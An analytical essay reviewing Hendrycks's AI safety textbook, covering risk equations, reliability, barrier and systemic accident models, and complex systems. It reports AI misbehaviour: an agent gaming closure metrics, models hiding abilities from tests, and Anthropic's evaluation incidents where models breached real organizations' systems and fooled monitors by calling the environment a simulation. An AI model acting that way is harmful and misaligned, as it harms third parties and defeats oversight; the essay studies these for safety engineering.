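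Hendrycks applies the equation to proxy gaming without using figures, but an invented case shows how the terms work. A company uses an AI agent to handle complaints and scores it by the number of cases it closes, so the agent learns to close some without solving them. It handles 10,000 cases a month and wrongly closes 1 percent of them. Each wrongly closed case could cost the customer $200, but customers bear only half of that on average because many notice and complain again. The monthly risk is

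10,000 × 0.01 × $200 × 0.5 = $10,000.

| Term | Value in the example | Ways to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10,000 cases | Watch for signs of gaming and withdraw the agent early |
| Probability | 1 percent | Train the agent towards solving the customer's problem |
| Severity | $200 | Limit its power, for example to small claims |
| Vulnerability | One half | Make cases easy to reopen and depend less on the agent |

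Halving any term halves the risk. Hendrycks uses the equation to justify three kinds of research: monitoring to reduce exposure, control to reduce probability and severity, and robustness to reduce vulnerability. These kinds of research match the terms only loosely. For example, he lists more accurate proxies under vulnerability, although in this case a better proxy would mainly lower the probability.

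In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of the Center for AI Safety's earlier online course, an oil and gas engineer had already objected to this matching. The engineer argued that exposure means being in the way of a hazard, whereas monitoring uncovers a hidden one. The reviewer, who had practical experience of industrial safety but none of machine learning, valued the course's use of several imperfect barriers. The review favored the simpler equation because it separates measures that prevent an accident from those that limit the damage. It also said that the course did not clearly state which hazard it was trying to control, and suggested a misaligned proxy goal.

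The objection about monitoring is partly about terminology, since an operator who discovers gaming can reduce exposure by switching the agent off. But the equation does leave out a step, because monitoring lowers risk only if somebody acts on the warning.

A common extension of the disaster equation divides the result by people's *ability to cope*, meaning their capacity to recover. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, so the risk becomes infinite. This conveys the stakes but makes the equation useless for comparing existential risks. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance would both count as infinite risks, so a policy that reduced the chance from the first to the second would seem to achieve nothing. Treating the severity as huge but finite avoids this problem.

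### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe a system by its reliability, the probability *p* that it performs a task correctly. Very reliable systems have similar-looking percentages, so it can help to count the nines:

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*).

A reliability of 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and so on. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer. Going from 50 to 75 percent adds more percentage points than going from 90 to 99 percent, but it only halves the failure rate.

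| Reliability | Nines | Average number of tasks to first failure | Chance of completing 1,000 tasks without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 | 99% |

The last column assumes that failures are independent, so the chance of completing 1,000 tasks at 99.9 percent reliability is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. Runs last about 1,000 tasks on average, but half fail by about task 693, because a few much longer runs pull up the average. If any single error ruins the job, a company that wants an AI agent to have a 99 percent chance of finishing a 1,000-step job needs about five nines (99.999 percent) of reliability at each step.

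Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that extra nines of reliability remain valuable when failure would be permanent. Under a simple model with a constant rate of catastrophe, each extra nine multiplies the expected lifetime of civilization by ten. However, nines don't measure the severity of failures, so a game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines even though the car's mistakes can kill people.

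Independence is also a doubtful assumption for AI. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Attackers also choose inputs deliberately, so if a chatbot fails on one request in 1,000, they will look for that request and then repeat it.

### Eight design principles

Hendrycks recommends building safety into a system from the start instead of repairing faults as they appear. His eight principles apply to both an AI system and the organization around it.

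| Principle | Ordinary example | Suggested use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A handbrake backs up the foot brake | Consult several moral theories so that none decides alone |
| Separation of duties | Different people keep two chemicals that explode when mixed | Use several specialized systems instead of one general one |
| Least privilege | Only the person in charge can open each chemical cupboard | Withhold internet access and administrator rights that a task does not need |
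| Fail-safes | A lift's brakes clamp shut if the cable breaks | Stop the system when its confidence falls too low |
| Antifragility | Bones and muscles grow stronger under load | Let the system learn from mistakes after release |
| Negative feedback | Sweating cools an overheated body | Disconnect or reset a system that becomes too powerful |
| Transparency | A pilot knows how to override the autopilot | Show operators how a model makes its decisions |
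| Defence in depth | People combine masks, distance and hand washing | Combine several kinds of safeguard |

Some of these principles can backfire. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, intending it to improve by learning from its conversations. It soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Hendrycks uses the case to show that a system able to adapt to hazards can also adapt in harmful ways.

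The fail-safe is harder to transfer to AI than the table suggests. A lift's brakes close when the cable loses tension, so they need no signal or decision. An AI system's confidence monitor has to work while the rest of the system is going wrong, and it would not trigger if the system were confidently mistaken. A kill switch has a similar weakness, since someone must notice the problem in time to use it.

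### Barriers and common causes

The *Swiss cheese model*, familiar from the 2021 research agenda, is a picture of defence in depth: an accident can happen where the holes in every slice line up. Hendrycks imagines an AI system with three barriers: training to refuse harmful requests, an artificial conscience, and other AI systems that watch for misbehaviour. Each stops 90 percent of the dangers that reach it. If the barriers fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

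0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. Each barrier has added one nine.

The result changes greatly if the barriers share a weakness. Suppose that a common cause defeats all three in 2 percent of cases, and that they fail independently 10 percent of the time in the rest. Then the share that gets through is

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 percent, 21 times as much. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would only lower this to 2.0 percent, whereas halving the common cause would lower it to 1.1 percent. Developers may therefore gain more by making their barriers different from one another than by adding more of them.

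AI safeguards could fail from a common cause. If a company builds both the artificial conscience and the watchdog from the same model, one misleading input might cause both to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how far their weaknesses overlap. Using several techniques would add no protection if they all had the same failure modes.

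Hendrycks also proposes layers of defense against unexpected abilities. A developer could increase computing power threefold instead of tenfold between training runs, screen each model for dangerous skills, release it to a few users at a time, and monitor it afterwards. He argues that these layers address largely different problems. They can still fail together because a model that recognizes tests might hide an ability during both screening and a closely watched early release.

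A *bow tie diagram* puts an accident in the middle, with measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the harm on the right. For a rock climber who might fall, chalk for a better grip goes on the left and a cushioned floor on the right. The Titanic showed that both sides matter. Its watertight compartments were meant to keep it afloat, but when they failed, it had too few lifeboats for everyone on board.

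In his diagram for proxy gaming, Hendrycks puts limits on the system's power on the left, with the preventive measures, and better anomaly detection on the right, with the measures that reduce harm after an accident. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer argued that the earlier course was wrong to put monitoring on the right, because an alarm that detects a wet floor can prompt someone to mop it but does not soften a fall. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that anomaly detection could stop people from using an AI system in dangerous situations, which also sounds like prevention. Specifying which event counts as the accident resolves the disagreement. Detection can limit the damage if the accident is the start of gaming, and it helps prevent the accident if the accident is the damage itself. The engineer added that the right side would be empty for an existential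 catastrophe.

*Fault tree analysis* works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Either a mechanical or an electrical fault can stop a pump, so engineers must guard against both. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat together, so removing any one prevents it. For AI, Hendrycks prefers a more flexible decision tree, whose first question might be whether one group is accountable for the system. If no group is, the risk is that everyone leaves safety to someone else. If one is, the next questions concern that group's beliefs, intentions and incentives.

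### What these models leave out

In Section 4.4.4, Hendrycks reports that safety engineers largely regard these three models as too simple and out of date, because the models represent an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human error. He gives three reasons why complex systems do not fit this description.

An accident can happen even when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown and software to switch off its engines once the sensors detected it. During the 1999 descent, the legs unfolded, the sensors registered this as a landing, and the software switched off the engines too early. Checking each part separately would not have revealed the problem.

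Causes can also form loops, in which case a fault tree has no first event at the bottom. For example, a program that ranks advertisements may measure their relevance by counting clicks, although people click more on whatever is at the top. If the program doesn't correct enough for this effect, an irrelevant advertisement can stay in first place because being there keeps bringing it clicks.

Finally, background conditions can matter more than any single event. If guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, a larger room will help more than asking the clumsiest ones to be careful. Hendrycks suggests that using fewer autonomous weapons might likewise do more good than adding safeguards to each one. Background conditions can also make safeguards less independent. Pressure to release a product quickly can weaken its testing, monitoring and staff training at the same time, even if a diagram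 shows them as separate barriers.

The engineer complained that the earlier course presented an alternative called STAMP, which analyses how a whole organization controls hazards, but never applied it. The textbook partly repeats this problem. Hendrycks uses the bow tie model, one of the models he criticizes, to analyse proxy gaming, but gives no comparable AI example for STAMP.

### Tail events and black swans

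The risk equations also become unreliable when rare events cause most of the harm. A *tail event* has a low probability and a very large impact, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. How much tail events matter depends on the distribution they come from. Human height has thin tails, so adding one very tall person to a large group barely changes the average. Musicians' income has a long tail, and the top 1 percent of artists earn about 77 percent of all revenue.

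In a long-tailed distribution, one event can dominate the average. If 1,000 accidents cost an average of $4 each and the next one costs $10,000, the average rises to about $14, although the typical accident costs no more than before. The last accident accounts for 71 percent of the total cost. An estimate based on only the first 1,000 accidents would have badly understated the danger.

Small errors in estimating probabilities matter too. Hendrycks describes a lottery that offers a 99.9 percent chance of winning $15 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10,000. On average, a player gains about $5. If the chance of losing is really 0.3 percent, the player loses about $15 on average. A cost-benefit analysis of such a bet is unreliable unless the analyst knows the probabilities very precisely.

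Ordinary testing can't easily provide that precision. An AI system that causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without one. More tests of the same kind mostly add ordinary cases. Hendrycks therefore recommends deliberately looking for extreme cases. Teams can ask "what if" questions, watch for emerging threats, rehearse emergencies and appoint a *red team* to attack the system. These methods can reveal unknown hazards, but they don't show how often the hazards would arise in normal use, because the testers have chosen unusual cases.

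A *black swan* is a tail event that most people could not foresee. A great earthquake in California would not be one, because people know it will probably happen, even if they don't know when. Being taken to the slaughterhouse is a black swan for a turkey that people have fed and sheltered all its life, because the turkey had every reason to trust them. Hendrycks thinks AI could produce black swans because it is new, complex and increasingly connected to other systems.

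He warns against waiting for more information when the next observation could be a disaster, and against treating a clean record as proof of safety. He also describes the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful precautions look unnecessary because nothing went wrong. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't tell us how much caution is worthwhile. A decade without a disaster could mean that the precautions worked, that the danger had not yet arrived, or that it had never existed.

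This part of the chapter is also hard to reconcile with its beginning. Hendrycks thinks precise risk estimates are unrealistic where black swans are possible, so nobody could verify that his suggested target of 0.01 percent per century had been met. He instead proposes demanding evidence of safety before a risky decision, though he concedes that such evidence might be impossible to find. In practice he favours slower deployment, limited access to the most powerful systems and early investment in safety research.

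### Could safety measures make things worse?

This kind of advice assumes that safety measures do more good than harm. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) questioned that assumption in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* The subtitle refers to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she is given the chalk, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

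Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

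It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They exempt measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

If the harm from a failure doubled every year, a measure that delayed the first failure by three years would make that failure eight times as harmful. To reduce the expected harm, the measure would also have to cut either the chance of failure or the damage by more than seven-eighths. The risk equation can represent this result only if the analyst remembers that lowering one term may raise another.

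One reply, which the philosophers call Optimism, rejects the first premise because safety can improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Approaching perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, while causing damage does not. Using AI for defence would not guarantee safety, because the balance between its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate, and protection could fail during even a brief period when the balance favoured harm.

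Mitigation targets the second premise. If we can't stop the climber from falling, we can put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues think the same obstacles apply, and that mitigation may change when failures happen. If it makes some failures happen earlier and others later, delaying some may add more harm than bringing the others forward prevents. But they concede that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which would make climbing easier and also let her slow a fall.

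The third reply, Holism, is that people might learn from the first failure, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. The philosophers respond that their reasoning applies again to each later climb, and that the benefits are too speculative to rely on. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who believes that a serious first failure would end the climbing for good.

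The best support for Holism comes from Cappelen and colleagues' own example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first place destroyed will then be the town instead of the much smaller village. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI catastrophe is not certain in the way the later attacks are, and that safety measures might bring it closer by making AI seem safe and attracting money. They accept that such cases are complicated. The example still shows a weakness in the second premise, since a worse first failure need not mean a worse future. If the final catastrophe is not certain, a measure that fails to prevent every accident may still make that catastrophe less likely.

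The third premise is true of only some measures. The philosophers cite Hendrycks as having a related concern. His rule against safety research that increases general capabilities would exclude some of the work that resembles chalk, but not all of it, because a safeguard can leave a model's abilities unchanged and still make investors more willing to pay for a stronger model.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) later published the argument in *Philosophical Studies*. In an online discussion, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon*, one reader called it an excellent point and worried that it applied to his own alignment methods. Another objected that the safety measure many people want is a pause in development. A pause would not fit the third premise, because it would stop the climb instead of helping the climber go higher. The philosophers mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions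 on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

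## Organizational safety and complex systems

In section 1.4, on organizational risks, Hendrycks informally discusses decisions about whether to build a safeguard, who checks it, and what happens when an alarm goes off. He returns to these decisions in sections 4.5 and 4.6 with the models that safety engineers use instead of a simple chain of events. Chapter 5 then treats both AI systems and the organizations around them as complex systems.

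### How organizations cause accidents

In section 1.4, Hendrycks argues that skilled staff and good intentions do not rule out disaster. In March 1979, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. One contributing cause was a maintenance tag that covered a valve's indicator lights, so the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. A month later, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

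Hendrycks thinks AI developers are in a worse position than nuclear engineers, who work from a well-established theory and test their components to extremes. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, and serious flaws can stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any amateur, seemed unbeatable until researchers found a strategy that let amateurs defeat it consistently. He sees this as another reason to release systems slowly.

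Much of the section concerns *safety culture*, the attitudes that determine how seriously an organization's members take safety. In a strong safety culture, people treat safety as an objective of their work rather than a constraint on it, and anyone can raise a problem without fear of punishment. As an example of a weak one, Hendrycks repeats a claim by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that until 1977 the US Air Force set the unlocking codes of its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. This would have made the locks useless even though they worked as designed. The Air Force has denied Blair's claim.

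Hendrycks recommends a *questioning attitude*, or continually looking for discrepancies in current conditions, and a *security mindset*, or asking how an adversary could make the system fail. He also recalls that before the first nuclear test, a Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He sees this as an example of researchers accepting some chance of extinction. It could equally illustrate the questioning attitude, since the team kept checking the calculation until the day of the test.

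All these cases come from organizations where something went badly wrong or nearly did. They show that poor habits can contribute to a disaster, but not how often organizations with the same habits avoid one. Researchers have approached that question by studying both accidents and organizations that seldom have them.

### Can good organization prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after studying the Three Mile Island accident, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee, and *tightly coupled*, meaning a change in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while Perrow classed a university as complex but loosely coupled and a dam as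 tightly coupled but fairly simple.

According to this theory, extra safety equipment can make a system less safe by adding interactions, as when two monitoring systems give operators contradictory instructions. A developer who accepts the theory should simplify the system and leave slack in it. Hendrycks accordingly suggests, in his conclusion to chapter 4, making systems more loosely coupled and helping operators notice hazards early. Perrow went further and argued that society should abandon nuclear power because no management could make it safe enough. Hendrycks does not use the theory to argue that some AI systems should never exist.

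By contrast, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed that aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants run hazardous technology for long periods with few accidents. The group called them *high reliability organizations*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later helped distil the habits of these organizations into five principles, which Hendrycks adopts without naming any of these researchers.

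| Principle | What the organization does | Hendrycks's suggested use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Studies near misses as well as accidents | Detect anomalies, though AI is poor at spotting near misses |
| Reluctance to simplify | Seeks several explanations of an incident | Generate and attack rival explanations |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watches the system closely at all times | Combine live data for operators |
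| Commitment to resilience | Rehearses problems it has not met before | Invent surprising drills |
| Deference to expertise | Lets those who know most decide, whatever their rank | Send each problem to the person or system best able to handle it |

Hendrycks fairly reports critics' doubts that these habits would work elsewhere. Operators in the organizations held up as models know their technology almost completely, and it has changed little for decades. Safety is part of what an airline sells, but in many businesses it competes with the main product. Air traffic controllers leave spare time between landings, so their system may not be tightly coupled, in which case it is not a counterexample to Perrow's theory. Staff with local expertise may also fail to see how their decisions affect the rest of the organization.

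The evidence is hard to interpret because several of these organizations have had repeated near misses. Perrow's supporters can attribute the escapes to luck, and his opponents to good practice. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found so many close calls that he judged Perrow's the better fit. Hendrycks calls the dispute unsettled. It is hard to settle partly because Perrow considers accidents inevitable but gives no rate, so even forty years without one can't refute his theory.

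The critics' objections are strong in the case of AI. Developers understand their models poorly, change them every few months and sell capability more than safety, so they lack most of the conditions under which the five principles have succeeded. But developers can partly choose how tight the coupling is. A company can loosen the coupling between its mistakes and everyone else by testing a model on isolated computers or releasing it to a few hundred users first. Such steps follow from Perrow's theory, and a high reliability organization would probably take them anyway.

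### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thought that both camps paid too much attention to reliability. A system can do exactly what its designers specified every time and still be dangerous, as the Mars Polar Lander was. She set out her alternative, the *System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP), at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It builds on work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who traced accidents through six levels, from government and regulators down to the work itself. Leveson applied STAMP to the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by American fighter pilots over Iraq, which killed 26 people, and to the contamination of a Canadian town's drinking water in 2000.

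STAMP treats safety as something each level of a system must enforce on the level below. Suppose an operator must keep the pressure in a boiler under a limit. The operator is the *controller*, the limit is the *safety constraint*, and the gauge provides *feedback*. The operator's beliefs about the boiler are the *process model*. If the gauge displays readings that are ten minutes old, the boiler may burst even if the operator follows every rule and no part breaks.

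Hendrycks says an analyst should describe the constraints and who enforces them, how enforcement can weaken over time, what operators must know about the system, and the political and cultural setting in which they make decisions. For an AI developer, this means writing down which conditions must never arise, naming the person or program that prevents each one, and checking that this person or program would detect when the safeguard stopped working.

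Engineers apply the model through *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Hendrycks mentions in only a few lines. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, and looks for *unsafe control actions*. An action may be unsafe because a controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, mistimes it, or stops it too early or too late. Finally, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe control action.

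Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on the most advanced AI systems. Starting from a published sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions and found causes that less structured methods might miss. Mylius also observed that leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but do not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. The study recommends using STPA to check existing measures such as capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, not to replace them. It gives some evidence that STPA makes an analysis more complete, but because it used a hypothetical case, it cannot show whether companies that use the method have fewer accidents.

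The last of the systemic models is *drift into failure*, which Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, described in a 2011 book of that name. One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw in its tail mechanism wore out. Over three decades, the interval between lubrications had grown from a few hundred flight hours to about 2,550. Each extension was modest and was approved. Hendrycks doesn't use an accident to illustrate drift, so these pages are more abstract than his account of Three Mile Island.

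In section 4.6 he extends the idea from companies to civilization, which could drift towards catastrophe as the risks from chapter 1 worsen one another. He says a war would make this more likely by making safety a lower priority for everyone. Drift is much easier to see afterwards, because safe organizations also change their procedures in small steps. Dekker's model implies that a developer should look at the combined effect of many small decisions, and STAMP's written constraints give the developer a way to check how much margin remains.

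### An application: Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The method can be applied to incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic believed these had no internet connection and told the models so in its prompts, but the environments were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. An analyst using STAMP would then ask what should have exposed the misunderstanding.

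The textbook predates the case, but a reader can apply its four headings to Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds for the public because it wanted to measure their full ability. The essential constraint was therefore that a model must not be able to reach anything outside its test. Irregular, which supplied the test environments, was the direct controller of that boundary. Anthropic was the controller one level up, since it chose the models, wrote the prompts and could halt the tests.

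**Process model.** Both companies believed that the environments were sealed. Everything else they did was reasonable only if that was true.

**Missing feedback.** Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organizations that it could reach had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that the review had not found. It discovered this incident in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

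**Weakening over time.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. From April it had run a company-wide security drive and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company was also producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults.

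Most of the remedies that Anthropic announced correspond to one of these gaps.

| Gap in control | Stated remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody confirmed that the environment was sealed | No internet access by default, and a check before every evaluation |
| Prompts described the environment but set no limits | Instructions that state which targets and actions are in and out of scope |
| Nobody was watching in time to step in | Continuous monitoring that ends the run and alerts a person |
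| Two companies shared the boundary | Common rules for all partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic investigated itself | A METR investigation with access to transcripts and staff |

Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but some of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed one incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was a simulation. A feedback channel can't correct an error it shares with the controller. This is another form of the common-cause problem from the earlier discussion of barriers.

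The case also shows that a purely organizational analysis leaves out the models' own behavior. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its later assessment withdrew much of that and found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. These findings can both be true, and Leveson's method can account for both because a model that acts on its own is also a controller with a process model, which a full analysis would cover. All the evidence so far comes from Anthropic itself. Context, Hendrycks's fourth heading, is the hardest for outsiders to fill in because it includes contracts, release schedules and who had the authority to delay a test.

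### What makes a system complex

Chapter 5 supplies the theory behind the systemic models. Hendrycks defines a *complex system* as one with many connected parts that together show *emergent* features, which nobody can in practice work out by studying the parts separately. A bicycle is not complex, because each part acts on the next in a traceable order. A box of gas has far more parts, but it is not complex either, because their average motion is enough to calculate its pressure. An ant colony is complex. It can build bridges and remember a food source for months or longer, although a single ant's memory lasts a few days at most.

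There is no agreed definition of complexity, so Hendrycks relies on seven hallmarks. He finds all of them in neural networks and in societies.

| Hallmark | In neural networks | In organizations and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Larger language models gain skills that smaller ones lack | A company has a culture that no single employee contains |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | A tiny change to an image can change its label | Well-funded projects get results, which bring more funding |
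| Self-organization | Training gives parts their roles without a plan | Staff and committees choose most projects between them |
| Self-organized criticality | A skill appears suddenly after long training | A campaign achieves little for years, then succeeds quickly |
| Distributed functionality | Many neurons share in detecting one feature | Work continues when people leave |
| Scalable structure | Error falls as a power of model size | Campaigns have national and regional levels |
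| Adaptive behaviour | A model follows examples in its prompt | Companies adjust to new rules |

Distributed functionality is a well-documented obstacle to interpreting neural networks, and it explains why Hendrycks doubted in chapter 3 that tracing circuits would ever explain a whole model. He uses the term self-organized criticality more loosely. Strictly, it means that a system moves towards a tipping point by itself, as a growing sandpile does. His evidence for it in neural networks is an experiment in which a model's accuracy on unseen examples stayed near zero for 100,000 training steps and approached 100 percent by a million. That change is abrupt, but it does not show that the network keeps returning to a tipping point.

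### Wicked problems and interventions that backfire

The chapter next sorts difficulties by the systems that produce them. A *puzzle*, such as a sudoku, has one right answer and provides all the information needed to find it. A *problem*, such as a faulty car, requires investigation, but the mechanic can tell when it is fixed. A *wicked problem* has no agreed explanation and no final solution, only better and worse responses, and each attempt to address it may change the situation. Hendrycks counts inequality, climate change, and AI safety as wicked problems. This fits his preference in chapter 4 for talking about reducing risk rather than solving alignment.

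He then gives examples of interventions that went wrong. Australia imported cane toads in the 1930s to eat beetles that damaged sugarcane, and the toads became a poisonous pest. In 1989, Mexico City restricted driving based on the last digit of a car's number plate. Emissions fell at first, but people bought extra cars, often old and dirty ones, and pollution rose above its earlier level. In 2012, Northern Ireland paid businesses slightly more for burning wood pellets than the pellets cost, so some of them heated empty buildings.

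Hendrycks interprets several such failures through *stable states*. A system may have forces that restore its old condition, much as a ball kicked up a hillside rolls back into the valley. It is better to change those forces than to push against them. The Netherlands, for example, built cycle routes that made cycling safe and often faster than driving, and people there now make about 27 percent of trips by bicycle. For AI, he recommends changing research culture and reducing competitive pressure instead of repairing one product after another. He also draws on the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who ranked twelve places to intervene in a system. Adjusting a number, such as a tax rate, is among the weakest interventions, and changing the system's goal is among the strongest.

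The chapter also describes successes, including the eradication of smallpox by 1980 and the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Both directly targeted a specific problem, which counts against any general preference for indirect measures. The failures differ in how much complexity made them hard to foresee. Few people could have predicted everything the toads would do, but anyone comparing the price of pellets with the subsidy could have foreseen the result of Northern Ireland's badly designed incentive. Hendrycks admits that his accounts of stable states and restoring forces are largely speculative.

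### Predictions or vocabulary?

In the preface Hendrycks says that the chapter offers "a useful vocabulary for discussing diverse systems". Parts of it do more than that. The *logistic map* is a simple equation for a population that grows when food is plentiful and shrinks when it is crowded:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ).

Here *x*ₙ is the population in generation *n* as a share of the maximum, and *r* is the growth rate. At *r* = 3.2, populations that start at 30 and 31 percent both end up alternating between about 51 and 80 percent. At *r* = 3.8, the same two populations are at about 18 and 79 percent after eight generations. The equation shows how a tiny measurement error can ruin a long-range forecast, and at which growth rates this happens.

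The power laws in the chapter also make testable claims. Within one country, a city's infrastructure grows as its population to the power 0.85, and crime as its population to the power 1.15. A city twice the size of another should therefore have about 1.8 times the roads and pipes but 2.2 times the crime. For language models, Hendrycks quotes a formula from the company DeepMind:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

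*L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that would remain at any scale, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. DeepMind estimated α at about 0.34, so doubling the model's size cuts the second term by about a fifth. Developers can use such a formula to plan for changes in average error, but they can't use it to predict when a model will learn to deceive.

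The chapter's five lessons for AI safety are much less exact:

- Theory alone can't reveal every hazard, so some experiment is necessary.
- A system may come to pursue its subgoals at the expense of the original goal.
- A safe system may become unsafe when developers scale it up.
- Large systems that work have usually grown from smaller ones that worked.
- A system that depends on people never making mistakes is unreliable.

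Most of these lessons are weak as predictions, because they describe only what may happen, and almost any outcome would fit. They are more useful as instructions. A developer following the third lesson, for example, would repeat safety tests after each increase in scale instead of relying on results from a smaller model. Careful engineers might do so without the theory, but the theory explains why the earlier results aren't enough to show that the larger model is safe.

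Whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly also depends on how researchers measure it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from scoring answers as wholly right or wholly wrong. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right only 8 percent of the time. As accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90 percent, accuracy on the whole answer jumps to 59 percent. A user who needs the whole answer still experiences a jump, but a developer who tracked accuracy per digit would have anticipated it.

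Hendrycks himself acknowledges that physicists regarded superconductivity as complex until they found that treating electrons in pairs made it simple to explain. Calling a neural network complex therefore partly reflects how little anyone currently understands it, and better interpretability research could change the classification.

### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

In chapter 4, Hendrycks applies the word "sociotechnical" to everything from a driver in a car to the whole economy. Like Hendrycks, other researchers look for the causes of accidents in people and organizations, but they also ask who decides what counts as an accident.

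The work of system-safety researcher Roel Dobbe is closest to the textbook. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he adapts Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that choices about a model alone cannot make it safe. He starts from the context of use, the people the system affects and the institutions around it, and treats safety as one of several values that designers must build into all of these. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), Raji and Dobbe examine real incidents and object to defining an accident as a departure from the designer's intent. That definition overlooks cases in which a system works as its designer intended and harms other people.

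For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about STPA and an older method that lists the ways each part of a system can fail. The practitioners thought such methods could help structure assessments of social and ethical risks, but expected them to be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson made the most political version of the argument in a *Science* editorial, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023). They held that technologists should not decide alone which risks and harms matter and whose values an AI system should follow. They also thought the public should debate whether anyone should build the most powerful systems at all.

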